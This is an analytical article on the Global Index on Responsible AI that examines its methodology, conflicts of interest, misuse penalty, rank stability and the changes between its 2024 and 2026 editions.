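The Center also reports that nine UNESCO assessments of how ready African countries are for ethical AI cite the index. UNESCO had appointed the Center to lead all nine assessments, so these citations mostly show the Center using its own work. Only four of the nine were complete when the annual report came out. A better sign of outside interest is UNESCO's report on women and ethical AI, which the Center says draws extensively on the index's gender findings.

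Other index makers also used the data. The Latin American AI Index used GIRAI as an input to its governance scores, and in 2024 Oxford Insights used GIRAI's data on public sector AI skills. This suggests some trust in the evidence, but it also makes the rankings less than fully independent of each other. A country may do well on two of them partly because both draw on the same researcher's answers.

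The Center counts more than 70 news articles and blog posts about the launch. One, on the Dutch government's website Digitale Overheid, reported that the Netherlands had come first, a result that gave the government little reason to question the method.

The Center's staff also help write policies that the index scores. Adeleke sat on the committee that developed Nigeria's national AI strategy, and he, Adams and a colleague joined the working group on South Africa's strategy. In the 2026 report, Adeleke and colleagues present Nigeria as an example of good practice and cite its strategy without mentioning his role. The report should have disclosed these roles, even though local researchers collect the evidence, others review it, and South Africa's poor result in 2026 hardly suggests favouritism.

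### An outside assessment and a correction

The Portulans Institute gives a brief outside assessment of GIRAI in a review of nine AI indexes. The review praises GIRAI's large research network and the range of data the network produced. The limitations it names are that the index measures stated commitments and policies rather than actual AI deployment, and that scores depend on available self-reported data.

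The first limitation is correct, and the index's makers say much the same. "Self-reported" is less accurate, because governments did not fill in the questionnaires. But the concern is fair, because much of the evidence consisted of documents governments had published about themselves.

The Center publicly corrected one error, an inaccurate map of Palestine that accompanied an example of good practice on page 37 of the first-edition report. In its *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), dated 22 July, the Center apologised, called the mistake purely technical, said it reflected no political position, and promised a revised version of the report. It did not explain what was wrong with the map. The mistake did not affect any country's score.

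### How the second edition calculates a score

The second edition is largely a new index. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, set out 38 indicators, of which 37 belong to one of three pillars:

| Pillar | What it covers | Indicators | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Government frameworks and initiatives on subjects such as children's rights, safety and procurement | 17 | 60% |
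| Civil society engagement | Work by civil society organisations, and ways for them to take part in government decisions | 5 | 10% |
| Enabling conditions | Outside data on matters such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and low-carbon electricity | 15 | 30% |

Universities and companies no longer earn points for their countries. This was partly to reduce the researchers' workload.

The same 37 indicators also fall into five dimensions, which cover the inclusion of marginalised groups, ethics and the environment, work and skills, safety and trust, and governments' own use of AI. Each dimension counts equally. The last indicator is a penalty for governments that use AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights. The formula is:

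Score = penalty × (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions)

The penalty is a multiplier between 0.90 and 1, and each pillar score is the average of that pillar's five dimension scores.

The new edition scores rules and their implementation separately. On each of the 17 policy subjects, a country can earn up to 16 points for frameworks and 6 for government initiatives, and the team then converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Up to 12 of the framework points depend on the type of document. The other four reward frameworks that:

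- apply across sectors;
- followed a public consultation;
- provide for implementation, for example through a budget or a responsible body;
- cover the subject thoroughly.

A framework loses 10% of its points if it exempts defence and security. It usually loses half if it is the only framework on its subject and covers just the state or just private bodies.

This is a clear improvement on the first edition's simpler scoring of frameworks. But it gives very little weight to whether a document is binding, which is odd for an index whose makers call for binding protections. A binding document scores only one point more than a non-binding document of the same type. If every framework in a country became binding without changing type, the country's overall score would rise by less than three points.

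The team also averages the scores when a country has two frameworks on the same subject, which is strange because a country could lose points by publishing guidance to go with a good law. For example, a broad law worth 15 points and a guideline worth 9 would together score 12.

The team counts up to three initiatives per framework and gives each two points, so a training course earns as many points as an independent oversight body. Yet Adeleke and colleagues warn in their report that training is no substitute for lasting institutions.

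### The coefficient and international cooperation

The enabling conditions pillar replaces the coefficient. Outside ratings used to adjust the points a country had already earned, but now they add points directly. Kosovo, for example, scored zero for AI policy but 18.59 overall, and all but 0.31 points of that came from enabling conditions.

This makes the calculation easier to follow, but it also gives countries credit for things that have little to do with AI. The ranking changes more when the team removes the share of electricity from low-carbon sources than when it removes any other single indicator. A country with many rivers and dams can score well on this indicator without any policy on AI's energy use.

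The 2026 edition has no indicator for international cooperation, the highest-scoring subject in 2024. A table in the methodology matches the indicators to the policy areas of the UNESCO Recommendation, and the row for international cooperation is blank. An international framework now counts only if it is binding within the country, so a government can no longer earn points just by adopting the Recommendation. EU law qualifies, and the researchers accepted the AI Act and two other EU regulations as evidence on ten subjects.

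### The penalty for government misuse

Researchers looked for credible evidence of government misuse in seven categories, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, AI weapons and discriminatory public services. They could record one case per category. One case reduces a country's score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%.

They found cases in 35 countries, and more than half involved mass biometric surveillance. The penalty also decided first place. Before penalties, the Netherlands led with 77.23, followed by France with 75.61 and Norway with 75.26. The Netherlands, which had ranked first in 2024, lost 10% of its score and came fifth. Norway had no recorded cases, so it kept its score and won. (The Global Center on AI Governance's press release gives Norway 74.66, but the pillar scores in the report produce 75.26.)

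Judging by the published scores, China was the only other country to receive the full 10% penalty. Because the deduction is proportional, it lowered the Netherlands' score by 7.7 points and China's by 4.8. The team counts categories of misuse and does not assess how severe each case was or how many people it affected.

Evidence of misuse is also easier to find in open societies. The researchers recorded cases in ten of 32 European countries but only three of 39 African ones. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also that a government that commits serious violations may still score relatively well. They argue that the variety of countries on the list shows that such evidence can be collected. This is a good reason to publish the cases but a weaker one for letting them change the ranking, since a country with no recorded cases may have nobody able to report them.

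### How stable the ranks are

The team recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, changing how it scaled, weighted and combined the indicators. The top and bottom of the table were the most stable, but about a third of countries moved by more than ten places even among the simpler, linear methods.

Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country:

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
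| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Israel | 41 | 28–52 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

These ranges understate the uncertainty. They come from 15 linear models, after dropping each country's best and worst results. They leave out geometric averages, which penalise uneven scores and changed the ranking most. The stated reason is that linear models stay closer to the index's design and are easier to interpret. That is reasonable for testing how stable the ranks are within that design. But whether strong institutions should make up for missing AI policies is open to dispute, and the published ranges do not show how much that choice affects the ranks.

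A few scores also rely heavily on estimates. Palestine lacked data for eight of the 15 enabling conditions and Kosovo for seven, and the team filled most gaps with averages from similar countries. Both Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved at least ten places in the ranking when the team left their gaps unfilled.

The methodology paper describes this statistical review as independent, but the 2026 report credits it to Daniela Benavente, one of the paper's seven authors. The tests are therefore not an outside audit, though they are still useful and include results unfavorable to the index.

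### What the second edition found

The average score was roughly 35 out of 100. It was 55 in the Global North, which here means developed economies, and 27 in the Global South. Of 135 governments, 128 showed some commitment to responsible AI.

Far fewer countries showed that they had acted on a framework than had one. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. A "case" is one country's coverage of one subject, so a single document can count many times. Peru's binding AI decree, for example, covers 13 subjects.

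Some of the implementation is missing because governments had little time to act. Peru's decree dates from 9 September 2025, three weeks before the evidence period closed, and a Colombian directive on disclosing government algorithms dates from the final day. But a single initiative was enough to count as implementation, so the 55% includes cases where a government did very little. Training courses and workshops were the most common activity, found in 70 countries, while only 28 had independent oversight bodies.

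In the Global South, 78% of framework cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. Governments everywhere were also more willing to regulate others than themselves. Transparency frameworks existed in 58% of countries, but only 18% had one requiring the government to disclose its own algorithms. More countries had frameworks on retraining workers (72) than on protecting them (39).

Some of the report's counts are inconsistent. In the summary, 164 of 215 recent frameworks are non-binding, but in the main text the figure is 150 of 197. Both are about 76%, so the conclusion holds.

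### Comparing countries across editions

Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing overall scores between editions, because the differences reflect changes in the method as well as changes in the countries. They compare only similar evidence, such as whether a framework exists, whether it is binding, and whether there is at least one initiative. To do this, they matched 14 of the new indicators to subjects from 2024 and reclassified some of the older evidence to fit.

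On this basis, governments did make progress. Among the 130 countries in both editions, the average number of subjects covered by frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. Binding rules spread much less evenly. Of the 76 cases where protections became enforceable, 67 were in the North, and 51 of those, or two-thirds of the worldwide total, came from the AI Act and other EU rules.

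Readers will compare the overall scores anyway, and some of the changes are dramatic. The pillar scores in the 2026 report show where each country's points came from:

| Country | 2024 score | 2026 score | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.81 | 53.34 | 30.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | −4.0 |
| Nigeria | 7.21 | 45.93 | 30.7 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 0 |
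| Kenya | 8.79 | 39.53 | 22.9 | 2.3 | 15.9 | −1.6 |
| South Africa | 27.61 | 29.68 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 0 |

Nigeria's score rose 38.7 points, including 12.5 from enabling conditions, which could not earn points in 2024. Kenya's rose 30.7 points, including 15.9 from enabling conditions. So roughly a third of Nigeria's improvement and half of Kenya's came from the change in scoring rather than new policy.

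The rest has several causes. Both governments produced national AI strategies during the period, and Nigeria issued detailed data protection rules in 2025. But Nigeria's Data Protection Act, which the 2026 report also cites, dates from mid-2023 and was already available to the first edition's researchers. The old coefficient probably also held down both countries' scores. Still, the change in policy looks real. Nigeria's 2024 total means that its frameworks and actions averaged at most 9 out of 100 after adjustment. In 2026 its AI policy score was 51.18, slightly above the United States' 51.08.

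The United States fell by 19.5 points. The penalty accounts for 4.0 of these, and US universities and companies no longer count toward the country's score. Germany lost 13.8 points and the Netherlands 16.7, which suggests that the new method is harder on countries near the top. Policy may also have contributed to the US decline, since President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the published scores do not show by how much.

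South Africa's score rose slightly, but the country fell from 42nd place to 77th, and from first in Africa to eleventh. In 2024 its universities, civil society groups and companies supplied 13.7 of its 27.6 points. Of these three, only civil society counted in 2026, at half the weight, and it supplied 4.4 points. Points for enabling conditions more than made up for the loss, but other countries gained from them too. With equal weights for the three pillars, South Africa would have scored 39.1 instead of 29.68, which helps explain why its range reaches up to 48th place. Its government had few AI frameworks in either edition, and under the new method its other scores do less to offset that.
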